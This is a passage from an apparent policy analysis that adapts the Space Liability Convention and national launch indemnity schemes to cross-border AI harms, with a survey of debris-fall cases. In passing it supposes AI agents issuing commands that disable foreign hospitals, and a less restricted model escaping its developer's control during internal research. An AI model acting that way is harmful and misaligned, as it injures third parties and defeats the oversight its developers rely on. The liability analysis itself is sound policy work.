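The Convention's one-year limit could work for AI if the year started only when State E knew about both the damage and the host state. The reasonable diligence rule needs more care. In the Medicare case, Australia learned of the June 2026 intrusion in September. Under a copy of Article X, it could argue that it had until September 2027 to claim. The United States could reply that a careful government would have noticed the intrusion in June, so the deadline was June 2027. The treaty should not count any period in which a developer knew about an incident and failed to report it.

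There should also be a final deadline, perhaps ten years after the incident, so that governments do not have to answer claims about models nobody can examine any more. An exception could cover illnesses that take longer to appear.

The later stages could be shorter than in the Liability Convention. Six months is long enough to negotiate once both sides have the logs, and a permanent list of commissioners could cut the time to form a commission to two months. If the claimant still had a year to prepare its claim and the commission a year to decide it, the process would take 32 months instead of 42.

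### A technical panel

A commission of three lawyers or diplomats would have trouble judging whether a log was complete. The Liability Convention does not mention experts, though a commission could appoint some under its power to set its own procedure. An AI treaty should create a permanent list of specialists in computer security and AI. The commission could choose three from the list who have no recent financial links to the developer or either government.

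The panel would report within about four months on whether the logs were authentic, which model issued the commands, and whether those commands caused the hospitals' systems to fail. It could inspect confidential records at the developer's offices and give both governments its findings without handing over the model's weights.

The panel could also replay the incident on an archived copy of the model. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the replay might not produce the same commands. But suppose the suspected model produced a very similar sequence in 60 of 100 trials and the only other candidate did so in 2. If the panel had considered the two equally likely to be responsible before the test, the odds would now be 30 to 1 that the suspected model was responsible, a probability of about 97%.

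That figure would be too high if the archived copy differed from the version in use at the time, or if the panel had overlooked a third model. The panel should therefore use a replay only to support the logs. If the logs were missing and several models behaved alike, the panel might be unable to identify the source. State E would then have to rely on the presumption against a developer that had failed to keep its records.

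## How national laws pass the cost to private companies

When a state pays compensation under the Liability Convention for a company's accident, its taxpayers bear the cost unless domestic law passes it to the company. Governments usually do this by licensing rocket launches and satellite operations, requiring licensed companies to insure against damage to other people, and giving the state a legal right to recover from the company what it has paid abroad.

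### Two indemnities in opposite directions

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's liability. In space law, the company usually indemnifies the state by agreeing to reimburse it for claims, and the state may also indemnify the company for any amount above a limit.

Suppose a Norwegian company's rocket falls on a sawmill in Sweden, and Norway pays Sweden €100 million. If Norwegian law let the state recover up to €60 million from the company, taxpayers would pay the other €40 million. If the law had no limit, the company would owe the full €100 million. Sweden gets the same amount either way, because the Convention does not cap what Norway owes.

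### How the United States sets the amount of insurance

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses American launches and re-entries. It sets the required insurance for each licence based on the "maximum probable loss", which its report to Congress defines as the greatest loss from injury or property damage that one can reasonably expect from the launch or re-entry (FAA, 2021).

Under the regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, the FAA treats harm to outsiders as "reasonably expected" if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million. For harm to the government's own property and staff, the threshold is 1 in 100,000.

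Since April 2015 the FAA has estimated these losses by simulating thousands of accidents, in which the rocket fails at different moments and in different ways. The software predicts where each fragment will land and whether it will hit a person or a building. Each simulated accident has a probability, and the FAA adds up these probabilities to find the chance of at least one casualty (a death or serious injury), at least two, and so on.

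Suppose the simulations for one launch show a 1 in 1 million chance of at least 10 casualties, a 1 in 10 million chance of at least 30, and a 1 in 100 million chance of at least 80. The FAA would plan for 30 casualties and ignore the possibility of 80. At $3 million per casualty, that comes to $90 million. With another $20 million for damaged buildings, the company would need $110 million of insurance.

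The FAA has used the $3 million figure since 1988, when juries often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident. A study it later commissioned suggested roughly doubling the figure, which would raise the insurance in this example to $200 million. The researchers had no space claims to work from, because no launch or re-entry had ever killed or seriously injured anyone not involved in it. The FAA was still reviewing the study when it reported to Congress.

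The calculation leaves out the worst accidents by design. FAA's *Financial Responsibility*, a page for licence applicants, states that the maximum probable loss is "NOT the maximum possible loss". The law also caps the required insurance at $500 million for claims by outsiders and $100 million for government property, or less if the world market does not offer that much at a reasonable cost. A company can set aside its own money instead of buying a policy.

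The policy must protect the company's customers and contractors as well as the American government. The participants must also waive claims against one another. If the rocket explodes and destroys a customer's satellite, the customer bears that loss and cannot sue the launch company or the firm that made the engine. These cross-waivers prevent a chain of lawsuits among the participants, but they do not affect people outside the project.

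### One accident through the American layers

The government covers claims above the required insurance, up to a limit. U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* sets that limit at $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, which according to the FAA was worth about $3 billion in 2016. Consumer prices have risen by about a third since then, so the limit is probably around $4 billion now, although this is not an official figure. The company is liable for anything beyond that.

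The following example uses the $4 billion estimate and supposes that the FAA required $200 million of insurance. The rocket crashes in northern Mexico.

| Total damage | Insurer pays | Government layer | Left with the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $0 |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $800 million | $0 |
| $5 billion | $200 million | $4 billion | $800 million |

The government layer covers a careless company but not one whose wilful misconduct caused the harm. Payment is also less certain than the table suggests, because the government can pay only if Congress provides the money. Once a court decision indicates that liability may exceed the insurance, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The statute adjusts the government layer for inflation but limits a plan for a single accident to $1.5 billion, with no stated adjustment. It is unclear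 how Congress would handle a larger claim.

Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018), a post on a space law blog, describes a hypothetical case in which a foreign company with an American licence has an accident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. Congress might not want to cover a foreign company's losses, and the statute would not require it to.

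The United States would owe Mexico the full $5 billion under the Liability Convention, whether or not Congress agreed to provide the money. The layers affect only who bears the cost within the United States.

A foreign claim could also leave taxpayers paying more than the table shows. Above the government layer, the regulation appears to let the United States recover money from the company only if the company is itself liable. The United States would owe Mexico compensation even if nobody was careless, but a court applying domestic law might find that a careful company owed nothing. Taxpayers would then pay the last $800 million too. They would also pay much of it if the company was liable but went bankrupt.

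Who pays also depends on when the accident happens. For an orbital launch, the required insurance can end 30 days after the rocket releases its payload. If a claim from the licensed launch arises after that coverage ends, federal regulations in the eCFR provide for the government to pay from the first dollar. If a rocket stage destroyed a house two years later, taxpayers could therefore pay for damage that an insurer would have covered in the first month.

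No claim has yet reached the government layer. *Commercial Space Launch and the April 2023 Starship Mishap*, a Congressional Research Service briefing on a failed SpaceX test flight, notes that liability had never exceeded the required insurance. Congress created the scheme in 1988 as a temporary measure and has extended it many times. The latest extension, in a defence bill that SpaceNews reported on in December 2024, moved the expiry date from September 2025 to September 2028. This is the deadline for licence applications, so the scheme can still cover a later launch if the company applied in time.

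### Britain, France and Estonia

Britain sets a fixed limit on satellite operators' liability to the government rather than calculating a separate loss for each mission. Under the Outer Space Act 1986 and the Space Industry Act 2018, operators must indemnify the government against claims by third parties. Until the recent changes, the usual limit was €60 million, or about £50 million. Operators had to hold insurance up to that amount, and the government covered anything above it.

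In September 2026 the government announced that the limit would depend partly on how an operator behaves. The default remains £50 million, according to the minute the UK Space Agency published on 12 November. An operator can reduce it to £20 million by meeting one of two sets of criteria, or to zero by meeting both. The criteria reflect the government's priorities of security and sustainability in space. The new limits apply to licence applications received after 1 December 2026. Britain's temporary waiver for satellite-servicing missions, which also covers lunar missions, does not depend on these criteria.

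The government could therefore pay up to £50 million more per claim than before. It expects the changes to cost about £700,000 a year on average, plus £900,000 a year if an operator applies to license a large constellation. In nearly every year the cost should be zero, and nobody has yet claimed for damage by a satellite licensed in Britain. If every claim cost the full extra £50 million, an average of £700,000 a year would mean about one claim every 70 years.

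Perry wrote in 2025 that national laws on space liability had seen no noteworthy innovation in recent decades. Britain's variable limit on liability is arguably an exception, because it rewards precautions before an accident happens. But an operator that has met the criteria for a limit of zero has no direct financial reason to prevent damage to others, although it still has its own satellite and reputation to protect.

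France also limits what the company has to pay. Its 2008 space law makes the operator liable for damage to third parties, but the state pays anything above a ceiling set in the licence, normally between €50 million and €70 million, unless the harm was deliberate. GAO, the American government's audit office, reported in 2012 that France, China and Russia set no limit on what the state would cover. It added that nobody had tested any government's promise to pay.

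Estonia may take the opposite approach. *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 26 November the Estonian cabinet backed a bill under which an operator could have to reimburse everything the state had paid to another country, even if the operator was not at fault. Operators would normally need €60 million of insurance per incident, but they could owe more than that.

The table shows how each scheme would divide a claim for 300 million in the local currency if the American launch company had to buy $110 million of insurance and the French licence set a ceiling of €60 million.

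| Scheme | Company and its insurer | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, launch | $110 million | $190 million |
| Britain, default limit | £50 million | £250 million |
| Britain, one set of criteria met | £20 million | £280 million |
| Britain, both sets met or liability waived | £0 | £300 million |
| France | €60 million | €240 million |
| Estonia, under the bill | €300 million | €0 |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes the Estonian company can pay the full €300 million. If the company had €60 million of insurance and €30 million of other assets, the state could recover at most €90 million, even with no legal limit on recovery, and taxpayers would pay the remaining €210 million.

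### The same chain for AI developers

Applying this chain to AI developers is original analysis.

Suppose State E claims $60 million for its hospitals and State A pays. State A's law should then let it recover the money from the developer without proving fault. Otherwise State A would owe compensation for a careful developer's accident and could not recover it from anyone, a gap that seems to exist at the top of the American launch scheme. The law should also require the developer to set money aside or hold insurance that covers State A as well as the company.

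State B, where the company trained the model, would find it harder to recover money because the company is foreign and might have no assets there once training ended. State B could require a bank guarantee from the company before it starts a large training run. An agreement between the two states on how to share compensation might make the guarantee unnecessary, provided State A could pay.

Cross-waivers would suit AI less well than rockets. A satellite company and a launch provider can negotiate as equals and inspect each other's work, but a small software firm usually has to accept a developer's standard terms and cannot examine how the model was trained. A waiver might be reasonable between a developer and a large cloud company, but a hospital that buys an AI agent should still be able to sue if the agent fails.

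### A model bill for strict liability

Some proposals would make AI developers directly liable to victims. The most detailed recent example is a model bill for American states, published on 24 July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The accompanying summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), argues that frontier developers should face the same strict liability as companies engaged in other extremely hazardous activities.

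The bill itself, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, covers developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, though a state could choose another figure. They would be liable without fault if a model caused at least one of the following:

- 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness to 500 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

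The deaths and injuries could come from one event or build up over twelve months. Property damage could also build up over that period. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

Under the bill, if one company trained a model and another substantially modified it, a victim could claim the full amount from either. The company that paid could recover a share from the other according to how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that released open weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years. Independent businesses that only used or hosted the model would not be liable under the bill, but victims could still sue them under other laws.

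The thresholds would exclude many serious accidents. If a model caused $900 million in property damage and no other qualifying harm, victims would have to rely on ordinary law, but at $1.1 billion they could claim without proving fault. An early victim might not know whether the total would ever reach $1 billion. State E's hospitals would probably get nothing under the bill, because their losses are far too small and its definition of critical infrastructure concerns systems vital to the United States or to the state that passed the law. The bill also doesn't provide for reimbursing a government that has paid a foreign claim.

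The bill has no insurance requirement, no limit on what a developer owes, and no provision for public money if the developer cannot pay. Victims of a very large catastrophe could therefore win in court but receive only a fraction of their losses. Tsalidis argues that no victim, user of the model or insurer could absorb damage on this scale, but the developer may not be able to either.

The bill may even unintentionally make insurance harder to obtain. To prevent developers from passing liability to their business customers, it voids any contract that requires "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a developer for liability under the act. Read literally, this would include an insurance policy, because an insurer is such a person and promises to indemnify the developer. A court might read the clause more narrowly in light of its purpose, but a legislature should add an exception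 for insurance and might need another for government indemnities.

### Making other developers pay the remainder

In a different proposal, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) suggests that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible company can afford, the other frontier AI companies should jointly pay the rest. Friedman models this on American insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers cover claims against an insurer that has failed.

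Each company's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating the risk from the company's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose a developer causes $40 billion in damage and can pay only $15 billion. If a formula assigned four other companies 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the remaining $25 billion, they would pay $10 billion, $7.5 billion, $5 billion and $2.5 billion.

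Friedman expects this to improve safety as well as compensation. A company that might have to pay for a rival's disaster has a reason to monitor the rival, share safety tools with it and agree on common standards. Companies also know more about one another's technology than regulators do and can react faster. They might form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and charge safer members less.

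The obvious objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear part of the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the other companies pay only after the responsible company has spent all its assets. Its owners would then have as much to lose as they do now, and the remaining cost of their recklessness would fall on companies able to notice it instead of on the victims.

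But Friedman is reluctant to insist on bankruptcy in every case. A failing developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and technology might go to a less careful competitor. A law could instead make the other developers pay for damage above a fixed sum and treat their contributions as loans that the responsible company must repay. This would keep the company in business, but a promise of rescue weakens its reason to be careful.

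A more serious problem is that the proposal measures risk by computing power, model size and revenue, which show how large a company is, not how carefully it tests its models. A large, cautious developer could owe more than a small, reckless one, and neither could reduce its share by hiring more safety staff. The formula should therefore include independent audit results or a company's incident record, even though these are harder to measure.

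The companies might also be unable to pay just when victims needed the money. A major AI disaster could lead investors to abandon the whole industry and governments to suspend similar models, so the other developers would lose income while facing a bill for billions. Companies that cooperate on safety might also be tempted to cooperate on prices. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful under American competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would have to be narrow enough to exclude agreements on prices.

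Shared liability would need some changes to work with an AI treaty. A host state with only one frontier developer would have no other companies to charge, so several host states would have to create a joint fund. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme would do little if courts rarely found developers liable. A treaty that made the host state pay, and a national law that let the state recover the money without proving fault, would largely solve that problem.

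### What insurers will cover

Friedman treated commercial insurance for AI catastrophes as something that might become available but that developers could not yet rely on. At the time, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, had prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. But some underwriters at Lloyd's of London had begun to cover losses from faulty AI tools through a start-up called Armilla.

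These developments concerned ordinary business risks, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information. They do not show that an insurer would cover a developer for hospitals failing in several countries at once. The exclusions are also optional, so a developer's cover depends on its policy.

An AI law that required only "adequate insurance" could therefore be impossible to obey, or could stop any company that insurers refused to cover. The American launch law avoids this by taking account of what insurance is available and by letting companies use money they have set aside instead. The largest AI developers could set aside enough money, but smaller ones might have to join a mutual insurer or forgo frontier training runs.

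### Setting a limit without a loss record

Regulators can sometimes set an insurance amount without past claims. The FAA had no record of injured outsiders, but it can still require insurance for rockets because engineers know roughly how a rocket breaks up, how its fragments fall and where people live along its path.

AI developers cannot simulate accidents in the same way. Nobody can list all the tasks customers will give a model or all the systems it might enter, and a criminal may look for a situation the tests missed. An estimate that some loss had a 1 in 10 million chance of happening would depend mostly on the assumptions behind it.

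AI losses may also occur in many places at once. A fault in a popular model can affect thousands of customers on the same day, whereas a rocket falls along one path. If the incident in State E cost $90 million and the same fault caused nineteen similar incidents elsewhere, the total would be $1.8 billion, far more than insurance for one incident would cover.

The definition of one incident therefore matters. The American launch regulation applies the insurance limit to the total claims from a particular launch, which is easy to identify. An AI law could treat all damage from the same fault in the same version of a model within twelve months as one incident. Without such a definition, a developer with a $100 million limit might owe that amount once or twenty times, depending on how a court counted the incidents.

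Regulators could start with a few standard scenarios rather than a probability. For example, an agent might disable fifty hospitals, or a model might help a criminal shut down part of an electricity grid. Independent experts would estimate the cost of each scenario, and the developer would have to hold enough money or insurance to cover the most expensive one its model could plausibly cause. A model that could not operate computers by itself might need much less cover than one sold for running hospital systems.

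The limit would still be a political choice, because the experts would have to decide how bad a scenario to include. But the public could see what a $2 billion limit was meant to cover. The government should review the figure every year and after any serious incident, since a more capable model could make the old scenarios too mild within months.

### Would a public backstop reward risk?

A public backstop is government money used to pay damages when the company and its insurers do not. Under an AI treaty modelled on the Liability Convention, the host state would have to provide one, because it would owe the victim state the full amount even if the developer went bankrupt. The host state could still choose whether to promise a solvent developer a limit on how much it must reimburse the state.

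A promise to cover a company's damages above a set amount can make the company less careful. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $2 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is $20 million a year, so the measure is worth buying. If the company has to pay only the first $500 million, its own expected saving falls to $5 million a year, which is less than the measure costs.

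A company with no backstop but only $500 million in assets has the same reason to skip the measure, since it cannot lose more than it owns. Removing the backstop would therefore improve the incentives of rich companies much more than those of poor ones. Compulsory insurance helps only if insurers can tell which companies are safer and charge them less.

The main argument for capping a company's liability in spaceflight is commercial. The FAA says the American scheme protects launch companies from catastrophic liability and lets them compete with foreign rivals whose governments offer similar protection. If states that host AI developers followed the same reasoning, they might compete to offer the lowest cap, which would shift more of the risk to taxpayers.

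A host state should therefore start without promising to cover AI developers' liability above a limit, as Estonia proposes for satellite operators. That would be harsh on a careful developer that had one disastrous accident, and it might discourage smaller companies from entering the market. If the government decided that these drawbacks were too serious, it could offer to limit liability for developers that met certain conditions.

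The developer should pay a fee for the protection and always bear a substantial part of the loss, so that its liability could never fall to zero as a British satellite operator's can. It should also have to pass independent safety tests and report incidents promptly. If breaking those conditions contributed to the accident, the state should be able to recover the full amount from the developer. The American exclusion for wilful misconduct would be too narrow here, because a company can ignore an obvious danger without intending harm.

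The protection should not cover a model running without its normal safeguards, as in OpenAI's internal research on Medicare. American launch law similarly gives no government layer of coverage to companies flying reusable suborbital rockets under an experimental permit. A developer experimenting with a less restricted model has more control over where the model runs and who can use it than after release, so the developer should bear the whole cost if the model escapes that control.

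## Debris falls and collisions that led to no claim

Canada's claim over Cosmos 954 is still the only formal claim under the Liability Convention, although much more debris falls now than in 1978. The US Space Force issued alerts for nearly 820 objects re-entering the atmosphere in 2025, up from 110 a decade earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Watch the skies* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Most debris burns up or falls into the sea, but some has landed on farms, roofs and the grounds of a warehouse.

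The table lists ten cases in which a state might have considered a claim.

| Object, place and year | Launching state | Reported damage | Foreign victim? | Origin admitted? | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skylab space station, Australia, 1979 | United States | None of note | Yes | Yes | A town issued a joke fine |
| Cosmos 1402, Indian and South Atlantic Oceans, 1983 | Soviet Union | None | No victim | Yes | Nothing |
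| Falcon 9 stage, Sumenep, Indonesia, 2016 | United States | An animal enclosure | Yes | Yes | SpaceX collected the debris, and accounts of compensation conflict |
| Part of a Dragon spacecraft, Australia, 2022 | United States | None of note | Yes | Yes | Australia notified the UN |
| Space station battery pallet, Florida, 2024 | United States, perhaps Japan | A roof and two floors | No | Yes | The family claimed from NASA |
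| Rocket ring, Kenya, 2024 | France, perhaps the United States | Homes, according to a senator | Yes | Yes | No request and no payment |
| Starship, Turks and Caicos Islands, 2025 | United States | Minor damage to a car | Yes | Yes | Britain asked for a different flight path |
| Falcon 9 stage, Poland, 2025 | United States | A light and a field | Yes | Yes | Poland promised victims its own help |
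| Zhuque-2E stage, Minnesota, 2026 | China (suspected) | None | Yes | No | Local officials had it removed |
| Zhuque-2E stage, Borneo, Indonesia, 2026 | China (suspected) | None | Yes | No | Indonesia examined the pieces |

Five of these falls caused no significant damage, and the victims in Florida were American. Property damage from foreign debris was reported only in Kenya, Poland, Indonesia (in 2016) and the Turks and Caicos Islands, whose foreign relations Britain handles.

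### Most falls did little damage

On 18 October 2026 a nine-metre sheet of aluminium fell on an oil palm plantation near Sampit, in Indonesian Borneo. It landed about three kilometres from workers' housing, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia probes crash of suspected Chinese rocket fragment* (2026). People usually worked in that area but had already gone home. Indonesia would have had a strong claim if the sheet had killed one of them, but the Convention does not compensate people for a near miss, so Indonesia had nothing to claim for.

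Four days earlier, a farmer in Minnesota had reported a metal object about 11 feet across in a cornfield. Geo News' *Mysterious 11-foot object found in US cornfield* (2026) reports that its width matches that of the upper stage of another Zhuque-2E, launched on 15 September. The object landed in a township with 117 residents, and nobody reported any damage.

The Falcon 9 that fell on Poland in February 2025 broke a light and slightly damaged a field, according to VOI's *SpaceX Rocket Debris Falls And Hits Farmer's Field In Poland*. In TVP World's *Farmer threatens legal action against Musk's SpaceX*, the farmer Marek Fagasik said his losses were "not that big" because the debris fell in winter. He wanted compensation but did not know how to get it.

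Claims this small are rarely worth a government's time. Suppose Poland spent €40,000 on lawyers and officials to recover €3,000 for the field. It would lose money even if the United States paid in full, because the Convention does not expressly cover the cost of preparing a claim. By contrast, the European Space Agency has offered between €200,000 and €500,000 for a technical study of the same re-entry, according to Defence24's *Case of rocket debris in Poland under scrutiny once again*.

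Governments can also spend money on precautions and then have no damage to claim for. At least nine countries prepared for the fall of Cosmos 1402, another Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, after it failed to eject the reactor into a higher orbit in December 1982. The main body fell into the Indian Ocean in January 1983, and the reactor core came down over the South Atlantic two weeks later. Researchers later detected strontium from the core in Arkansas rain, but only in traces. These governments could not argue, as Canada had, that dangerous debris had made their land unfit for use.

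In January 2026 a Chinese Zhuque-3 stage weighing about 11 tonnes passed over Europe in its last orbits, and British officials told mobile networks to test the emergency alert system. The stage fell into an ocean, so Britain too had costs but no damage.

Thirteen rocket pieces have washed ashore in the Philippines in four years, most with Chinese characters or parts of the Chinese flag. Philippine authorities advise people not to go to sea when China announces a launch from Hainan. A fisherman who stays home loses a day's income, but the Convention probably doesn't cover that loss because nothing has damaged his boat. In any case, the Philippines had not joined the Convention by 2026.

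### Some victims lived in the launching state

The clearest damage in the table was in Naples, Florida. Sky TG24's *Detriti spaziali, incidenti sempre più frequenti* (2026) reports that a piece of a battery pallet from the International Space Station went through a roof and two floors and narrowly missed a resident. NASA confirmed its origin.

The Convention does not cover a launching state's own nationals, who have to rely on domestic or diplomatic claims (Brown 2026, *In 2024, a piece of a 5,800-pound battery pallet*). In 2024, a piece of a battery pallet hit an American family's house. The family sought about $80,000 from NASA, and it is unclear whether NASA paid. Under the American statute for such claims, victims normally have to show negligence. If the piece had hit a house in Mexico, Mexico could have claimed without showing negligence.

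The pallet had reached the station on a Japanese cargo ship, so Japan may also have been a launching state. If so, the United States could have tried to claim from Japan on the family's behalf, though no such claim is known. Article VII does not make clear whether a launching state's nationals can benefit from a claim against another launching state.

Debris has landed in the country that launched it in other cases too. In May 2024 part of a Dragon spacecraft struck a roof in North Carolina. In the 1990s a piece of an American rocket hit an Oklahoma woman, which the Irish Times calls the only documented case of debris hitting a person. Part of a Chinese booster also reportedly injured a boy slightly in Shaanxi province, China, in 2002. This pattern is probably due partly to the United States and China launching many rockets and having a lot of land for debris to fall on.

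### Doubt about where the debris came from

Disputes over where the debris came from explain few of the falls that led to no claim. In eight of the ten, the launching state or the company acknowledged that the object was theirs.

Investigators can often identify debris quickly, even without an admission. Indonesia's research agency calculated that the used Zhuque-2E stage passed near Sampit at about 5:36 pm, according to Okezone's *BRIN Ungkap Benda Misterius di Sampit Diduga Puing Roket China ZhuQue-2E* (2026). Residents had heard a rumble at about 5:30. The close timing, together with the material and shape of the pieces, would be good evidence before a Claims Commission.

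Debris fell on western Uganda in 2023, including one piece that landed on a roof. Investigators concluded only that it could belong to SpaceX. Uganda would have needed better evidence of its origin to claim compensation from the United States.

Tracing debris to its source is a much bigger obstacle to claims in orbit than on the ground. In November 2025, China postponed the return of three astronauts because it believed a small piece of debris had struck their spacecraft, Shenzhou-20, as Gamereactor's *Kinesiske astronauter får utsatt hjemreise etter at romfartøyet ble truffet av vrakrester* reports. Unless China can trace the fragment, it doesn't know which state to claim from. According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, untraceable debris is far more likely to damage an object in space than something on the ground. China would also have to prove fault. The 2009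 collision between two satellites led to no claim, even though both were identified.

### Help and payment outside the Convention

The 2016 fall in Indonesia is the incident most likely to have been settled informally. Two tanks from a Falcon 9 landed on small islands in the Sumenep area, east of Java. Spaceflight101's *SpaceX Rocket Parts Rain Down over Indonesia* says they damaged an animal enclosure but left the animals unharmed.

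Eleven days after the fall, Indonesia's space agency handed the debris to SpaceX. Kurniawan's *Lapan Hands Over Falcon 9 Rocket Debris to SpaceX* (2016) reported that the agency's head, Thomas Djamaluddin, said the owner of the damaged building could ask for compensation, "but it will be complicated". Six years later, another official recalled in Tribun Pontianak's *Wakapolres Sanggau Serahkan Dua Lempengan Roket Long March 5B ke BRIN Pontianak* (2022) that the American embassy had contacted SpaceX and that there had been a compensation process for damage to a building and animals. According to another account, the residents asked for nothing because they had already repaired the damage with help from the local police.

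These accounts contradict each other, and none gives a sum. An embassy may have handled a small loss without a formal claim, but there is no proof here that anyone received money.

After debris from a Falcon 9 rocket fell in Poland, the defence minister promised help to anyone affected and told his ministry's lawyers to find them. When asked whether the United States should pay, he said it was too early to decide, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish government pledges compensation over Falcon 9 rocket debris* (2025). There is no known record of any payment.

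Insurance may also help explain why some of these cases led to no claim. Muratordom's *Czy można ubezpieczyć dom od meteorytu lub upadku rakiety?*, a Polish guide to home insurance, says that insurers generally treat falling rocket parts like a falling aircraft. An "all risks" policy will usually cover them, though a cheaper policy might cover them only if it lists that danger. A homeowner whose insurer has paid has little reason to press the government to make a claim. None of the reports on the ten cases mentions such a payment, so this explanation is a guess.

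More often, governments arrange to return the debris. They were doing this before the Liability Convention, according to *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, an article in a Russian arbitration journal. After pieces of a Chinese Long March 5B landed in Borneo in 2022, Indonesia contacted China's space agency through the Chinese embassy and waited to hear whether China wanted them back. An Indonesian official quoted in Medcom.id's *Sampah Antariksa Jatuh di Lahan Sawit Milik Warga Kalbar* (2022) described this as part of carrying out the Liability Convention. But the rules on returning space objects are in the 1968 Rescue and Return Agreement, which also entitles a state to the cost of recovering and returning them. Australia cited that agreement when it told the UN about three pieces of the Dragon spacecraft in 2022.

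After Skylab fell, the Australian town of Esperance fined NASA $400 for littering. The fine was a joke, and a Californian radio host paid it 30 years later with his listeners' money, according to 24 Канал's *Невідомий об'єкт упав з космосу на кукурудзяне поле*, a Ukrainian news report. The payment had no legal significance.

### Diplomatic costs and the claimant's own launches

A government may also stay silent because it needs the launching state's goodwill. The evidence for this is circumstantial, since none of the governments involved is known to have given this reason.

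Poland relies heavily on the United States for its security, so a dispute over a light and a field would not have been worth straining relations. In 2020, a 12-metre pipe from a Chinese rocket landed in the village of Mahounou in Côte d'Ivoire, which borrows from China for large public projects. Both governments may have thought their losses were too small to justify a claim, so these ties do not prove that either held back for political reasons.

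A government can also ask for safer launches instead of money. The Starship debris that fell in January 2025 reportedly did minor damage to one car in the Turks and Caicos Islands. Britain asked the United States to change the flight path of later launches, which could protect many more people than a payment for the car would.

States that launch rockets have another reason for restraint, because a broad claim today could help support a claim against them later. The United States could try to make China pay for removing the Minnesota debris. But SpaceX hardware has landed in Indonesia, Australia, Canada and Poland since 2016, and those governments could then bill the United States for similar costs. This resembles Schwartz and Berlin's argument that states exposing each other to similar risks gain little from pursuing small claims.

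That reasoning fits the United States and China, but it cannot explain why Indonesia made no claim in 2016 or why Kenya has made none since 2024, because neither of those countries launches satellites on its own rockets.

### Why Kenya's silence matters most

A ring weighing about 500 kilograms fell on the village of Mukuku in December 2024. Kenyan authorities took months to confirm that it came from a French rocket that had launched an American television satellite. According to the French space agency, the ring had been in orbit for more than 16 years.

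Daniel Maanzo, the senator for the area, told the New York Times that residents said the impact had damaged nearby homes. He also said the government had not told them where the ring came from. France's foreign ministry said Kenya had not formally asked for compensation.

Maanzo said the government had told residents it must first identify the owner, "because that's the one who is the source of negligence". But a claim under the Convention would not depend on negligence, and France would be an obvious state to claim from. Kenya could claim from the United States instead if the American satellite company's purchase counted as procurement by that country.

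Kenya may now be too late to present a claim. It had one year from when it identified France as the launching state, so if it did that in the first half of 2025, the deadline had passed by July 2026.

There may be a good reason, not made public, for the silence. Officials might have inspected the homes and found that the ring did little or no damage. But on the published facts, this is the best example of a state failing to use the Convention when it had a plausible claim.

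### Quiet settlements or a rule nobody uses?

One possible reading of these cases is that the Convention works because both sides know that the launching state would have to pay, so they settle small losses quietly, without a formal claim. The official's account of Sumenep supports this reading, and Cosmos 954 partly supports it, because the Soviet Union paid without admitting liability. Such settlements would also be hard to find, so there may be more of them than the public record suggests.

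National laws provide some indirect support. The Estonian bill reported by Teige makes sense only if Estonia thinks it might one day have to pay another country.

The opposite reading is that nobody uses the Convention. Kenya is the strongest evidence for this, followed by Poland, where the rocket's owner was known but the Polish government offered its own help instead of asking the United States to pay. The Turks and Caicos case is weaker evidence because Britain raised the matter, though it is not known to have sought money.

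The six other cases provide little evidence for or against the Convention. It could not have produced a payment for harmless falls such as Skylab's, so these should not count as failures of the treaty. Nor could it have produced one for an American family's claim against the American government.

The second reading fits the evidence better for small losses. If quiet settlements were common, Poland and Kenya would be likely places to find one, but neither has reported any payment from abroad. The only case of a large loss is Cosmos 954, which led to a claim and a payment.

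Future debris falls may test the Convention better than past ones have. Experts quoted in *The risk of space debris falling to Earth and causing deaths* (David, 2026) say the chance of debris causing a casualty is still low but has risen with the number of launches. A study for the FAA concluded that by 2035 debris from SpaceX's satellites alone could kill or injure someone every two years. SpaceX disputed the study and said its satellites burned up completely, but after a piece turned up on a Canadian farm in 2024, it accepted that about 5% of the mass of some satellites might survive. If debris killed somebody abroad and the victim's government still made no claim, the case for calling the Convention a dead letter would be much stronger.

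### What the pattern predicts for AI

These predictions for AI are original analysis and rest on only a few cases.

If an AI treaty copied the Convention's procedure, most small AI harms would probably lead to no claim. Suppose agents from State A's developers cause 400 unrelated incidents in State E in one year, with an average loss of $5,000 and a total loss of $2 million. If each claim costs State E's government $30,000 to prepare, no single claim is worth making, and all 400 would cost $12 million. One combined claim could be worthwhile if it cost $300,000, so the treaty should allow governments to combine unrelated incidents into one annual claim.

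Even then, many losses would go unclaimed because nobody had noticed them. A few wrong entries in a supplier's database are much easier to miss than a nine-metre sheet of metal on a plantation. Developers might apologise or pay some victims privately, as companies already do after other software failures. Host states would rarely have to pay, so the treaty would give them little incentive to prevent these harms.

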